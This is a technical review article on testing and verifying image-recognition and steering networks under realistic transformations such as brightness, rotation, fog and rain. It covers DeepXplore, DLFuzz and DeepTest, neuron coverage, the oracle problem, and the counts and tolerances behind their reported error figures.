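# Testing deep neural networks with realistic image changes: DeepXplore, DeepTest, and the proofs that followed

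## Realistic image changes, errors and proofs: the basic terms

Deep neural networks sort photographs into categories, read traffic signs and, in experimental cars, compute a steering angle from camera images. Developers usually measure a network's accuracy on a set of labelled pictures not used in training. Those pictures cover only the conditions that someone photographed, and a network that scores well on them can still fail when the same scene is slightly darker or the camera is slightly tilted. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows a pair of images in which a driving network correctly steered left on the first but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

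Two lines of research deal with this kind of failure. In software engineering, researchers generate altered pictures in bulk and look for wrong outputs. DeepXplore is an early example, and Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) followed it with DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that drive cars. In formal verification, researchers try to prove that no setting of a given change makes the network fail, for example that no rotation up to 30 degrees does. Both need an exact description of the image change and a rule for what counts as an error.

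### A network as a function

A digital image is a list of numbers, one per pixel in a grey picture and three per pixel in a colour one. The numbers run from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), and many programs rescale them to between 0 and 1. A network is a function f from that list to an output, built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The popular choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) works through a toy network with the two inputs 0 and 1. One neuron has weights 4 and 1, so its sum is 1, which ReLU passes on. Another neuron in the same layer has weights 0 and −2, so its sum is −2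 and the next layer receives 0. A classifier outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A steering network outputs a single number, the steering angle.

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights by following a gradient, the list of rates at which the error changes as each weight changes. Pei and colleagues instead hold the weights fixed and compute a gradient with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which an output changes as that value changes. This gradient gives a direction in which to alter the image, so a program that searches for failures can follow it instead of trying changes at random.

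### Transformations with a few parameters

The seed image, x, is the original picture. A semantic transformation, T, is an image change with a real-world meaning, such as dimmer light or a tilted camera, and θ is its setting. The test image is T(x, θ). The parameter range is the set of settings under study, for example all rotations from 0 to 30 degrees. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) use the same construction with different letters in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, and count the parameters of each transformation. Rotation and hue shift have one each, brightness and contrast together have two, and a square patch that hides part of the picture has three (its size and the two coordinates of its corner).

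The transformations in this literature fall into four families. In the geometric rows below, (u, v) is the position of a pixel.

| Family | Transformation | What it does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photometric | Brightness | replaces each pixel value x with x + β | β |
| Photometric | Contrast | replaces each pixel value x with αx | α |
| Geometric | Rotation | moves (u, v) to (u cos q − v sin q, u sin q + v cos q) | q |
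| Geometric | Scaling | moves (u, v) to (s₁u, s₂v) | s₁, s₂ |
| Geometric | Horizontal shear | moves (u, v) to (u + sv, v) | s |
| Geometric | Translation | moves (u, v) to (u + t₁, v + t₂) | t₁, t₂ |
| Blur | Averaging filter | replaces each pixel with the mean of a k × k neighbourhood | k |
| Weather | Fog, rain | applies a stack of image filters | the filters' settings |

The formulas leave out some steps the software has to perform. Adding 50 to a pixel at 230 would exceed the maximum of 255, so software clips the result to 255. On the scale from 0 to 1, brightness and contrast together become min(max(αx + β, 0), 1). Clipping can remove all the detail from a bright sky. Rotated pixels rarely land on grid points, so the program has to interpolate between neighbours and fill the empty corners of the frame. The interpolation method and the corner fill have little to do with the road, but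 both affect the network's input.

Artificial weather is the least exact of these families of image changes. Tian and colleagues made fog and rain by combining Adobe Photoshop filters, and grouped the results with blur as convolutions (operations that mix each pixel with its neighbours). That grouping is reasonable as a description of the arithmetic, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a single photograph does not record distance. Artificial fog can therefore more easily be unrealistic than a change in brightness.

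### Why pixel distance is a poor measure

Most early work on the reliability of image networks studied a different set of changes. Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original and that a person would classify the same way, but that the network classifies differently. Closeness is judged by a norm, a fixed measure of the size of the change. The norm can be the sum of the absolute changes in all pixels, the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, or the largest change in any single pixel (the maximum norm). A norm-bounded perturbation is any change whose size stays below a limit, and the images within that limit form a ball around the seed image. For the maximum norm, a common limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

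Adding 50 grey levels to every pixel of a road scene produces a change with a maximum norm of 50/255, about 0.196, which is over six times the common limit. Yet the change has only one free parameter, and a driver would still read the scene easily. It is also an ordinary setting in DeepTest, which varies brightness from 10 to 100 in steps of 10.

Widening the ball to 0.196 lets every pixel change by up to 50 levels independently of the others, so the ball also includes pictures covered in static that no working camera would produce. It can also include pictures with the evidence removed. If a lane marking has grey level 200 and the asphalt has 100, lowering the marking by 50 and raising the asphalt by 50 puts both at 150, and the marking disappears. A network that fails on this picture has not shown a defect that anyone should want to repair. Rotation can require an even larger ball. Turning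 a picture with a sharp edge can change a pixel from black to white, which is a change of 1 in the maximum norm, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so only a network that gives the same answer for all images could be correct on the whole ball.

Mohapatra and colleagues point out that the norm ball is formally a special case of T(x, θ), with one parameter for each pixel value. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that means 3,072 parameters, while a rotation has one. A semantic transformation traces a thin curve or sheet that runs a long way through the space of images, while the ball fills a small region in every direction, so a network that behaves well on one need not behave well on the other. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this for networks that resist norm-bounded changes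 but not spatial ones.

The small ball has one advantage, which is that a change too faint to see cannot change the correct label, so nobody needs to check the image. Pei and colleagues make the same point when they criticize adversarial testing, noting that once a change is visible, someone has to check that the old label still applies.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978 and observe that a human is the last resort when no automatic procedure will do. Checking thousands of generated pictures by hand takes a lot of work. Driving poses a further problem because nobody can write down the specification. Tian and colleagues remark that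 doing so would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

One workaround is differential testing, which gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. The method had worked well on ordinary programs. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of 144 papers, reports a study that compared seven implementations of Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, and found 16 faults. Those seven programs implement the same algorithm and should agree exactly, but separately trained networks can differ without either being wrong. If two networks put a picture in different classes and only one class is right, at least one network is wrong, but two steering angles a degree apart may both be safe. Pei and colleagues concede two limits. The method needs at least two networks for the task, and it can't detect a mistake that all of them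 make. They thought shared mistakes were unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently.

The alternative, metamorphic testing, needs only one system. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking how outputs relate to each other when they cannot be checked individually. Suppose a program returns 34 as the length of the shortest route from c to a in a network of two-way roads that is too large to check by hand. The shortest route from a to c must have the same length, so a tester can run the program again with the ends swapped, and a different result reveals a fault. Such a rule, linking the outputs for an input and its transformed version, is called a metamorphic relation. For images, one such relation might be that adding light rain should not change the steering angle much.

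The rule that rain leaves the correct steering angle unchanged is a judgement about driving and needs a tolerance, whereas it is a theorem that a two-way route is equally long in both directions. Tian and colleagues note that requiring identical angles produces too many false alarms, while allowing wide deviations misses real errors. They add that the relation fails for large changes, such as a 30-degree rotation, after which the correct angle may be different. A metamorphic relation is also only a partial oracle, because a network that steered straight ahead on every picture would satisfy the rain rule. This is one reason to start from a seed image with a human label.

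### Local robustness: refuting it and proving it

With an oracle in place, one can state the property that both testers and provers care about. A network is locally robust at a seed image if its output stays correct over the whole parameter range. For a classifier and a seed image of class c, this means that the margin

f_c(T(x, θ)) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(T(x, θ))

is above zero for every θ in the range, where f_j is the score for class j. For a steering network it means that the angle stays within the tolerance for every θ. The word "local" matters, because the property concerns one picture and says nothing about the next. (Huang and colleagues ask only that the class stay the same over the region. For a seed image that the network classifies correctly, this comes to the same thing.)

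Local robustness must hold for every setting, so a single setting with a negative margin, called a counterexample, disproves it, but positive margins at a thousand settings don't prove it, because the network may fail at a setting nobody tried. Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate this with a test of a million rotation angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Even if the network is right at 30 and 30.00009 degrees, it could still be wrong at an angle in between. Testing can prove local robustness if a transformation has finitely many settings and all of them are tried. For example, a picture can be shifted by whole pixels in only so many ways, and Mohapatra and colleagues found that they could try them all at their image sizes.

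For continuous parameters, a proof has to cover the settings between the samples. A verifier is a program that tries either to find such a proof or to produce a counterexample. Many verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole range. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. If it is negative, the network may violate the property somewhere in the range, or the bound may be too low.

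Results for a whole test set therefore come in two forms. Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the network still handles correctly after a search for the worst setting. Because a search can miss failures, this figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images on which the network is locally robust. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved correctness over the whole range. It is a lower bound, since a verifier can fail to prove something true. For example, if a search finds failures on 24 of 100 test images and a verifier proves 61 safe, attacked accuracy is 76% and certified accuracy is 61%. The true robust accuracy is between these figures, because neither method has settled the other 15 images. If a paper reports only one figure, readers can't tell how far it is from the true robust accuracy. Some methods replace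 the proof with a statistical guarantee, so their certified figures hold only with a stated confidence.

### The field in 2017

By 2017 adversarial examples were well known. Researchers could take a picture that a leading classifier handled correctly, change it by an amount invisible to the eye, and get a wrong answer. Verifiers also existed, but they worked only on small networks. Each ReLU neuron has two modes, in which it either passes its sum on or replaces it with 0, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, roughly 10⁹⁰. A verifier doesn't have to check them all, but Huang and colleagues note that even simple properties lead to NP-hard problems, for which no efficient general method is known. Pei and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both wrote that no verifier of the time scaled to networks of real-world size.

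Pei and colleagues wanted to test networks ranging from 52 neurons, in a classifier of handwritten digits, to 94,059, in the image classifier ResNet50. They gave up the guarantee of a proof so that they could test the large networks. Their tool, DeepXplore, searched all of the networks for errors on a single laptop. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold, partly guided the search.

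## DeepXplore: errors found where several networks disagree

DeepXplore takes an unlabelled picture that several networks put in the same class, alters it step by step until one network puts it in a different class, and counts the disagreement as an error. Pei and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that tell cars from faces and both classify a photograph of a red car correctly. The program changes the photograph to raise one classifier's confidence that it shows a car and lower the other's, and stops when the second classifies it as a face.

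### The search, step by step

Pei and colleagues used three networks at a time. For each seed image x, the program does the following:

1. It checks that all the networks put x in the same class, c.
2. It picks one network at random, F_j, to be the dissenter.
3. It picks a neuron n that no test image has activated so far.
4. It computes the gradient of a joint objective with respect to the pixel values, and modifies that gradient so that the change stays realistic.
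5. It multiplies the modified gradient by a step size s and adds the result to the image.
6. If F_j now disagrees with the other networks, the program saves the image, updates its record of activated neurons and moves on to the next seed image. Otherwise it goes back to step 3.

The joint objective is

(Σ F_i(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c]) + λ₂·f_n(x),

where the sum runs over all networks except the dissenter. F_i(x)[c] is the probability that network i gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of lowering the dissenter's confidence and of activating new neurons. Climbing such an objective by repeated small steps along its gradient is called gradient ascent.

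Suppose three networks give class c the probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, the third is the dissenter, and λ₁ is 1. The part in brackets is then 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 = 0.85. If a few steps bring the probabilities to 0.88, 0.79 and 0.40, it rises to 1.27. The objective includes the other networks' probabilities because a search that only lowered the dissenter's confidence might move all three networks away from c, leaving no disagreement to record.

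The whole run ends when the test images reach the level of neuron coverage the user chose. The published algorithm has no limit on steps for a single seed image, but there must have been one in practice, since many seed images produced no disagreement. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues gave up after 1,000 steps.

### Neuron coverage

For a test set T, a set of neurons N and an activation threshold t, neuron coverage is

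NCov(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. A picture that activates five neurons out of eight gives a coverage of 62.5%, and a second picture that activates one of the remaining three raises it to 75%. The formula printed in the paper has "for all x" where this one has "for at least one x". Read literally, the printed version would count only the neurons that every picture activates, and adding pictures could never raise the figure. The slip does no harm, because Pei and colleagues describe the measure correctly when they report their experiments, and later work such as *RobOT* (2021) uses the "at least one" reading.

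Neuron coverage was modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is of little use for networks because every picture runs through the same lines of code. Ten random inputs gave 100% code coverage of every network Pei and colleagues examined, while neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%.

DeepXplore also tested whether neuron coverage is related to what a picture shows. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, it compared 100 pairs of pictures of the same digit with 100 pairs of different digits. Each picture activated about 84 neurons. Pictures of the same digit had 74.2 of these in common on average, and pictures of different digits had 45.9. Different content does activate different neurons, but this experiment doesn't show whether activating the neurons that tests have missed would reveal errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics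 and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that several later studies cast doubt on this.

A coverage figure also means little without its threshold. Gao and Han re-implemented DeepXplore in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria* (2019) and generated ten error-inducing images at each of several thresholds. Average coverage on handwritten digits fell from about 95% at the lowest threshold to zero at the highest.

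### Lighting and occlusion

An unmodified gradient would change each pixel by a different amount and produce the kind of noise seen in adversarial examples. Pei and colleagues therefore modify the gradient before every step in one of three ways.

The lighting constraint allows only a uniform change in brightness. The program adds the same amount to every pixel if the mean of the gradient's entries is positive, and subtracts it if the mean is negative. For a small step, this increases the objective, because brightening every pixel by δ changes the objective by roughly δ times the sum of the entries, which has the same sign as the mean. In an image of three pixels with gradient entries 0.6, −0.1 and −0.2, the sum is 0.3, so the program brightens all three, even though darkening the second and third would increase the objective more.

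The gradient now indicates only whether to brighten or darken the image. On the scale from 0 to 255, with the step size of 10 that Pei and colleagues used for images, there are only about fifty settings between a fully black and a fully white picture, so a program could try them all.

For the second constraint, the program chooses a small rectangle anywhere in the picture and applies the gradient only inside it. Pei and colleagues meant this to simulate someone blocking part of the camera. However, each pixel inside the rectangle can change independently, so the result can be a patterned patch tuned to confuse one network, which is more adversarial than a finger on the lens.

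The third constraint simulates dirt. The program picks several tiny squares and sets the gradient to zero in any square where the mean gradient is positive. The squares that still change get darker on average.

None of the three constraints limits the total size of the change. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, but within that range a lighting search can continue until the picture is nearly black or nearly white. A disagreement between two networks about a nearly black picture does not reveal a defect worth repairing. Pei and colleagues do not report how many of their generated images a person could still recognize, so it is unknown how many of the differences they counted come from unrecognizable images.

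### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. Three of the datasets contain images: MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet (general photographs) and road pictures from a competition run by the online school Udacity, with the human driver's steering angle for each picture. The other two contain PDF files and Android apps, some of them malicious. For each network, the researchers drew 2,000 seed inputs at random from the test set. The coverage figures in the table below come from the slides of a talk they gave.

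| Dataset | Networks | Differences found from 2,000 seeds | Average coverage, random inputs → DeepXplore | Seeds needed for full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 30.5% → 70% | 9 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 1% → 69% | 35 |
| Driving | three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 3.2% → 59% | 12 |
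| PDF files | three malware detectors | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 18% → 70% | 6 |
| Android apps | three malware detectors | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 18.5% → 40% | 16 |

All the counts for images come from the lighting constraint. Pei and colleagues used the occlusion constraints only to produce sample pictures. A uniform change in brightness was enough to make the driving networks disagree on 86 to 96.5% of the seed images, and the ImageNet networks on more than 98%. These networks had good ordinary test accuracy, and the program took about a second on average to produce each test input. The result is strong evidence that ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to whether networks agree under different lighting. It is weaker evidence about how often a driver would encounter such a failure, because the brightness change could be any size.

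It is also unclear what counts as a difference between the driving networks. The objective uses the probability of a class, but a steering network outputs only an angle, and the paper gives no threshold for how far apart two angles must be. The examples in Pei and colleagues' slides contrast "turn right" with "go straight", which suggests a coarse division into directions, but a typical case among the 1,930 could be a swerve or a difference of a few degrees. The accuracies of 99.91 to 99.96% that they report for these networks are 1 minus the mean squared error of the angle, not the share of correct answers.

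The counts stand beside individual networks in the table, yet a difference is a fact about a group of networks. Pei and colleagues measured how strongly the search depends on the company a network keeps. They trained a small digit classifier, made slightly altered versions of it, and counted the steps to the first disagreement:

- If the two networks differed by one training example out of 60,000, the search found nothing in 1,000 steps.
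- With 100 different examples it took 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it took 257.
- One extra filter per layer, a small change to the architecture, brought the number down to 70.

A mediocre network can thus look almost faultless beside its near-copy, and a good one can collect hundreds of "errors" beside a bad one.

### What the coverage term contributed

On average, DeepXplore's images covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial examples. These seem to be percentage points, since a rise from 1% to 69% would otherwise be a gain of several thousand per cent. DeepXplore's advantage is unsurprising, because it searches for images that activate new neurons and the other two methods do not.

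In a more useful experiment from the same paper, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 digits, three times with the coverage term off (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it on (λ₂ = 1).

| Run | Coverage, off → on | Differences found, off → on | "Diversity", off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

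Coverage rose by little more than one point, and the number of differences fell by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues regard this as a good trade. In their view the raw number of differences is a poor measure, because anyone can multiply one failure by making tiny changes to the picture that shows it, and the coverage term leads to more varied tests. (The same reasoning takes some of the shine off the large counts in the first table.)

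DeepXplore's measure of variety doesn't support the argument well, though. "Diversity" here is the sum of the absolute pixel changes between a generated image and its seed image, averaged over the images, so two identical tests can both score high. This experiment used the lighting constraint, under which a greater distance from the seed mostly means stronger brightening or darkening. The three runs without the coverage term also differed from each other by up to 67 units, more than the term added in any run. I would not conclude from this table that coverage helps find more kinds of error.

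Another weakness is that neuron coverage reaches its maximum quickly, as the last column of the first table shows. Excluding the fully connected layers, whose neurons are hard to activate, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage of the image networks with between 9 and 35 seed images. For the driving networks it took 12 seed images and about 12 seconds. At that point the measure can't distinguish a dozen road pictures from the 5,614 in the full test set, and the search has no inactive neurons left to target.

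*DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), a blog post by the verification company Foretellix, raises an objection familiar to software testers. Neuron coverage measures how much of the existing system the tests exercise, so it can't show that an ability is missing. If nobody trained a driving network on left-hand traffic, tests can activate all its neurons without ever including left-hand traffic. In replies included in the post, Pei and his co-authors agreed completely and wrote that full neuron coverage gives no guarantee about all possible bugs.

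### Which network is wrong?

A disagreement does not show which classifier is wrong. The error may not be in the network that DeepXplore chose to dissent, and the seed images have no labels to check against. Suppose three networks all mistake a wolf for a husky, and on a slightly darker copy the dissenting network switches to "wolf". DeepXplore saves the darker copy as a failure, although the dissenting network is now correct.

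Foretellix points out that engineers who compare a system with a reference model normally trust the reference, but here no network is known to be reliable enough to serve as one. Someone must therefore review each disagreement and decide which answer, if any, is correct. In driving, more than one answer may be correct, because a car can sometimes pass an obstacle on either side, and two networks can reasonably differ on when it is safe to start a turn.

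The more serious limit is that DeepXplore misses errors that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues assume that developers mostly work independently, which does not match their own experiments. They trained all three driving networks themselves, using variants of one Nvidia design and the same Udacity pictures, so none of the three learned from anything missing from those pictures. The three digit classifiers are also closely related.

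When Foretellix pressed them on this, they accepted it as a limitation of differential testing but replied that testing one network alone would again require human labels after any visible change. Foretellix also asked about transfer, the tendency of images that fool one network to fool others. They answered that some failures in their experiments transferred and many did not, and that differential testing aims at those that do not. This fairly describes the method's purpose, and it means the method will miss failures common to every network on the market.

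### Retraining on the disagreements

Pei and colleagues also tried to repair networks by retraining them with the generated images. They added 100 of these images to the 60,000 training digits, labelled each by majority vote among the three classifiers, and trained for five more rounds. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. The classifiers had already scored between 98.3 and 99.0% on the standard test digits, so they could gain less than two points there. A three-point lead on those digits would therefore mean that retraining with the other images had lowered accuracy.

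Another weakness is the majority vote, which Gao and Han found "was not always correct". In their experiments with German traffic signs, they used the original human label of each seed image instead. They hid parts of the signs and searched for disagreements among three classifiers, whose accuracy on the resulting images was only 23.8%, 58.6% and 57.1%. Retraining with these images raised their accuracy to 85.5%, 90.0% and 90.4%. Some of that improvement may be memorisation, since Gao and Han appear to have measured it on the same images they had added to the training set.

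Disagreement is more informative when the tester knows how the networks differ. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". They generated images that the first network read as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the most similar training pictures. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled pictures. The method requires a network trained on clean data, which someone with polluted data may not have.

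### One network compared with itself

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for a second network. Their tool compares a classifier's answer before and after a change that is too small to see, and counts any change of class as an error. They call this differential testing, but in the terms of the previous section it checks a metamorphic relation: an invisible change should leave the class as it was. The objective is

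Σ c_i − c + λ·Σ n_i,

where c is the network's score for the original class, the c_i are its scores for the four closest rival classes, and the n_i are the outputs of ten chosen neurons. Gradient ascent raises the rivals and lowers the original class. An altered image that increases coverage and stays within a distance of 0.02 becomes a new starting point, so one picture can lead to several failures.

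On six of the networks from the DeepXplore study, with 20 random pictures for each, DLFuzz found on average 338.59% more failures than DeepXplore, with changes 89.82% smaller. The first figure is so high largely because DeepXplore moves on after one success per picture, so it could find at most 20 failures per network. DLFuzz could find several failures from the same picture, and it reached 47 on one digit classifier and 89 on VGG-16. Its coverage was only 2.86% higher on average. Guo and colleagues also tried four ways of choosing which neurons to activate, including choosing neurons that earlier tests had activated often and choosing ones they had activated rarely. All four performed about equally well, which would be surprising if the search works by reaching unused neurons.

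Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 of their generated images and found none whose correct label had changed. DeepXplore has no comparable check. The tradeoff is that DLFuzz goes back to tiny pixel changes, so its results don't show how networks handle a darker road or a dirty lens.

### More transformations

In a 2019 version of their paper, Pei and colleagues described DeepXplore's small set of transformations as a limitation. They explained that adding more is difficult because the search uses a gradient, which measures how the output changes as a transformation's setting changes, and this is hard to compute for snow or rain. They pointed to DeepTest, which covers a wider range of transformations.

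Gao and Han kept the comparison of three networks and added changes in contrast, translation, rotation, scaling, blur, sun glare, rain, water drops and fog. For weather, they laid a second picture over the road scene and used the gradient to set its opacity. This is sound because the blended image changes smoothly with opacity. Their rule for blur is harder to justify. They set its strength from the mean of the pixel gradients. That mean shows whether brightening the picture would help the search, but this has no fixed connection with whether blurring it would help.

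Gao and Han were also dissatisfied with the transformed images, which they judged to be often unrealistic and unlikely to occur on a real road. They used neural networks to generate images instead.

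## DeepTest: errors found by transforming labelled driving images

DeepTest needs only one network. It alters road pictures labelled with a human driver's steering angle, and counts an error when the network's predicted angle for the altered picture is too far from the human's. It can therefore find mistakes that all networks share, but the tester has to assume that the recorded angle is still correct after the alteration.

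Tian and colleagues tested three entries from the Udacity steering competition. Rambo, which came second, merges the outputs of three convolutional networks (networks that slide the same small filters across the whole picture). Its input is the difference between consecutive video frames. Chauffeur, which came third, uses one network to condense each frame into a short list of features and another, which has a memory, to compute the steering angle from the features of the last 100 frames. Epoch, which came sixth, is a single convolutional network. Its trained weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained it themselves. Their version had an error of 0.10, compared with the 0.08 reported by the Epoch team.

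### Nine transformations and a search that stacks them

Seven of the nine transformations have a grid of ten settings each. The symbols are those of the formulas given earlier.

| Transformation | Settings |
|---|---|
| Brightness | β = 10 to 100 in steps of 10 |
| Contrast | α = 1.2 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2 |
| Rotation | q = 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3 |
| Translation | t₁ = t₂ = 10 to 100 pixels in steps of 10 |
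| Scaling | s₁ = s₂ = 1.5 to 6 in steps of 0.5 |
| Horizontal shear | s = −1.0 to −0.1 in steps of 0.1 |
| Blur | averaging filters of 3, 4, 5 and 6 pixels; Gaussian filters of 3, 5 and 7; median filters of 3 and 5; one bilateral filter |

Fog and rain, the other two, have no grid.

The grid includes only increases in brightness and contrast, so it doesn't cover DeepXplore's guardrail failure, which occurred on a darker picture. Some of the upper settings are also severe. At α = 3, every pixel value above 85 reaches the maximum of 255, so much of a daylight scene turns white.

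DeepTest uses a greedy search to combine transformations, keeping whatever brings an immediate gain. It takes the top image from a stack of seed images, applies two transformations with random settings, and checks whether the result raises neuron coverage. If it does, the program saves the new image, adds it to the stack, and tries the same two transformations first in its next attempts on the current image. After a set number of failed attempts, it moves on to the next image in the stack.

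Because successful images go back on the stack, a picture can pass through two transformations, then four, then six. The algorithm doesn't limit the total or check that the road is still recognizable. Tian and colleagues justify using coverage by assuming that a network behaves similarly on inputs with similar coverage, so raising coverage should expose new kinds of behaviour.

### The rule for an error

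The network passes on an altered picture if

(label − output)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig,

where the label is the human driver's angle for the seed image and the output is the network's angle for the altered one. MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures, and λ is a number that the tester chooses to balance false alarms against missed errors.

DeepTest's final rule compares the network's output for the altered image with a human label, so it works only on labelled seed images. It uses the network's output for the original image only as part of an average. Tian and colleagues call this rule a metamorphic relation, but that term fits only the rule they started with, which was that a network should give the same angle before and after the change.

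With a tolerance of 10 degrees, a network that steers 9 degrees too far left on a clear picture and 9 degrees too far right in rain passes, even though its steering changed by 18 degrees. A network that is 11 degrees off in both conditions fails, although the rain made no difference. The second case was probably uncommon, because the networks had mostly handled the seed images well. Their mean squared error was 0.035 on those images and 0.41 on the flagged images made from them.

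The tolerance also grows with the network's ordinary error. Epoch, the least accurate of the three, has the loosest limit and Rambo the strictest, so error counts for different networks are not directly comparable.

To exclude large rotations and shifts, for which the human label may no longer hold, Tian and colleagues add a filter. They count errors for a transformation at a given setting only if

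|MSE_(trans, param) − MSE_orig| ≤ ε,

that is, only if the network's average error at that setting is close to its average error on the originals. The reasoning is that a setting which invalidates the labels will push the average up. But a setting that the network handles badly on nearly every picture pushes the average up too, and the filter then removes it from the count. A network that swerved on all brightened pictures could come out with no brightness errors at all. What remains are isolated failures at settings the network mostly copes with.

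Sideways shifts show how uncertain the labels are. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, trained networks on the same Udacity data and corrected the steering angle when they shifted an image horizontally, because a shifted image looks like the view from a car in a different position on the road. DeepTest keeps the old angle for shifts of up to 100 pixels, on frames 640 pixels wide, and relies on the filter to discard the settings where this goes wrong.

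### How large is the tolerance?

Tian and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.06 for Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 stands for a steering angle of 25 degrees. With λ = 5, their usual setting, the rule allows a squared error of 0.30. The square root is about 0.55, or 13.7 degrees. A car with axles 2.8 metres apart and its front wheels at 13.7 degrees drives in a circle with a radius of about 11 metres, so a network could turn this sharply on a straight road and still pass the test.

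The 0.06 that Tian and colleagues list as Rambo's reported mean squared error appears to be a root mean square error, the square root of the quantity in the formula. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, report that Udacity ranked the entries by root mean square error and that Rambo scored 0.056, which rounds to 0.06. A true mean squared error of 0.06 would also be implausibly bad for a top entry, since its root is 0.245. Du and colleagues had a network with a root mean square error of 0.19, which they describe as not much better than answering zero for every picture.

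If 0.06 is the root mean squared error, the mean squared error is 0.0036, and the rule allows a deviation of √0.018 ≈ 0.134, or about 3.4 degrees. At that steering angle, the same car would drive in a circle with a radius of 48 metres.

So the column of reported errors is almost certainly mislabelled. Tian and colleagues' own measurements (0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo, 0.10 for Epoch) are so close to the reported errors that they are probably root mean squared errors too. It is less clear which number their program used in the rule. The tolerance was about 3.4 degrees if the program computed a true mean squared error, and 13.7 degrees if it used the printed 0.06. If the original error was 0.0036, the filter would also remove little, because an ε of 0.03 would admit settings at which the average squared error is nine times as high.

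(Both figures in degrees depend on the scale that Tian and colleagues describe. Du and colleagues describe the recorded steering value differently, as the inverse of the turning radius.)

### The 6,339 errors

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported these errors:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
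| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

The paper's body text swaps the totals for fog and rain, but its two results tables agree with each other and with the figures given here.

One network under one effect, Rambo in fog, accounts for 4,112 of the errors, or 65%. All other combinations of network and effect account for 2,227. Tian and colleagues do not investigate the cause, but it may be related to Rambo's input. Rambo receives only the differences between frames, and fog shrinks these by lowering contrast. The 4,112 errors look like one weakness found repeatedly. That weakness is useful to know about, but the total error count is a poor guide to how many distinct defects the three networks have.

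The simple transformations produced only 5% of the errors, 330 in total, and 144 of those came from brightness changes. Tian and colleagues applied the filter only to these transformations. They argue that fog and rain should not change the correct steering angle, and that the guided search combines several transformations, so no single one can be filtered out. The first argument is reasonable, but the second explains only why they couldn't use the filter. The problem it was meant to solve remains, because the guided search can combine large rotations and shifts.

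The counts depend heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple (ε = 0.03) | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 7 | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The total number of errors falls from 39,690 at λ = 1 to 3,464 at λ = 10, and the data provide no basis for calling any one value of λ correct. Raising the filter's ε from 0.01 to 0.05 at λ = 5 increases the number of errors from the simple transformations from 95 to 641.

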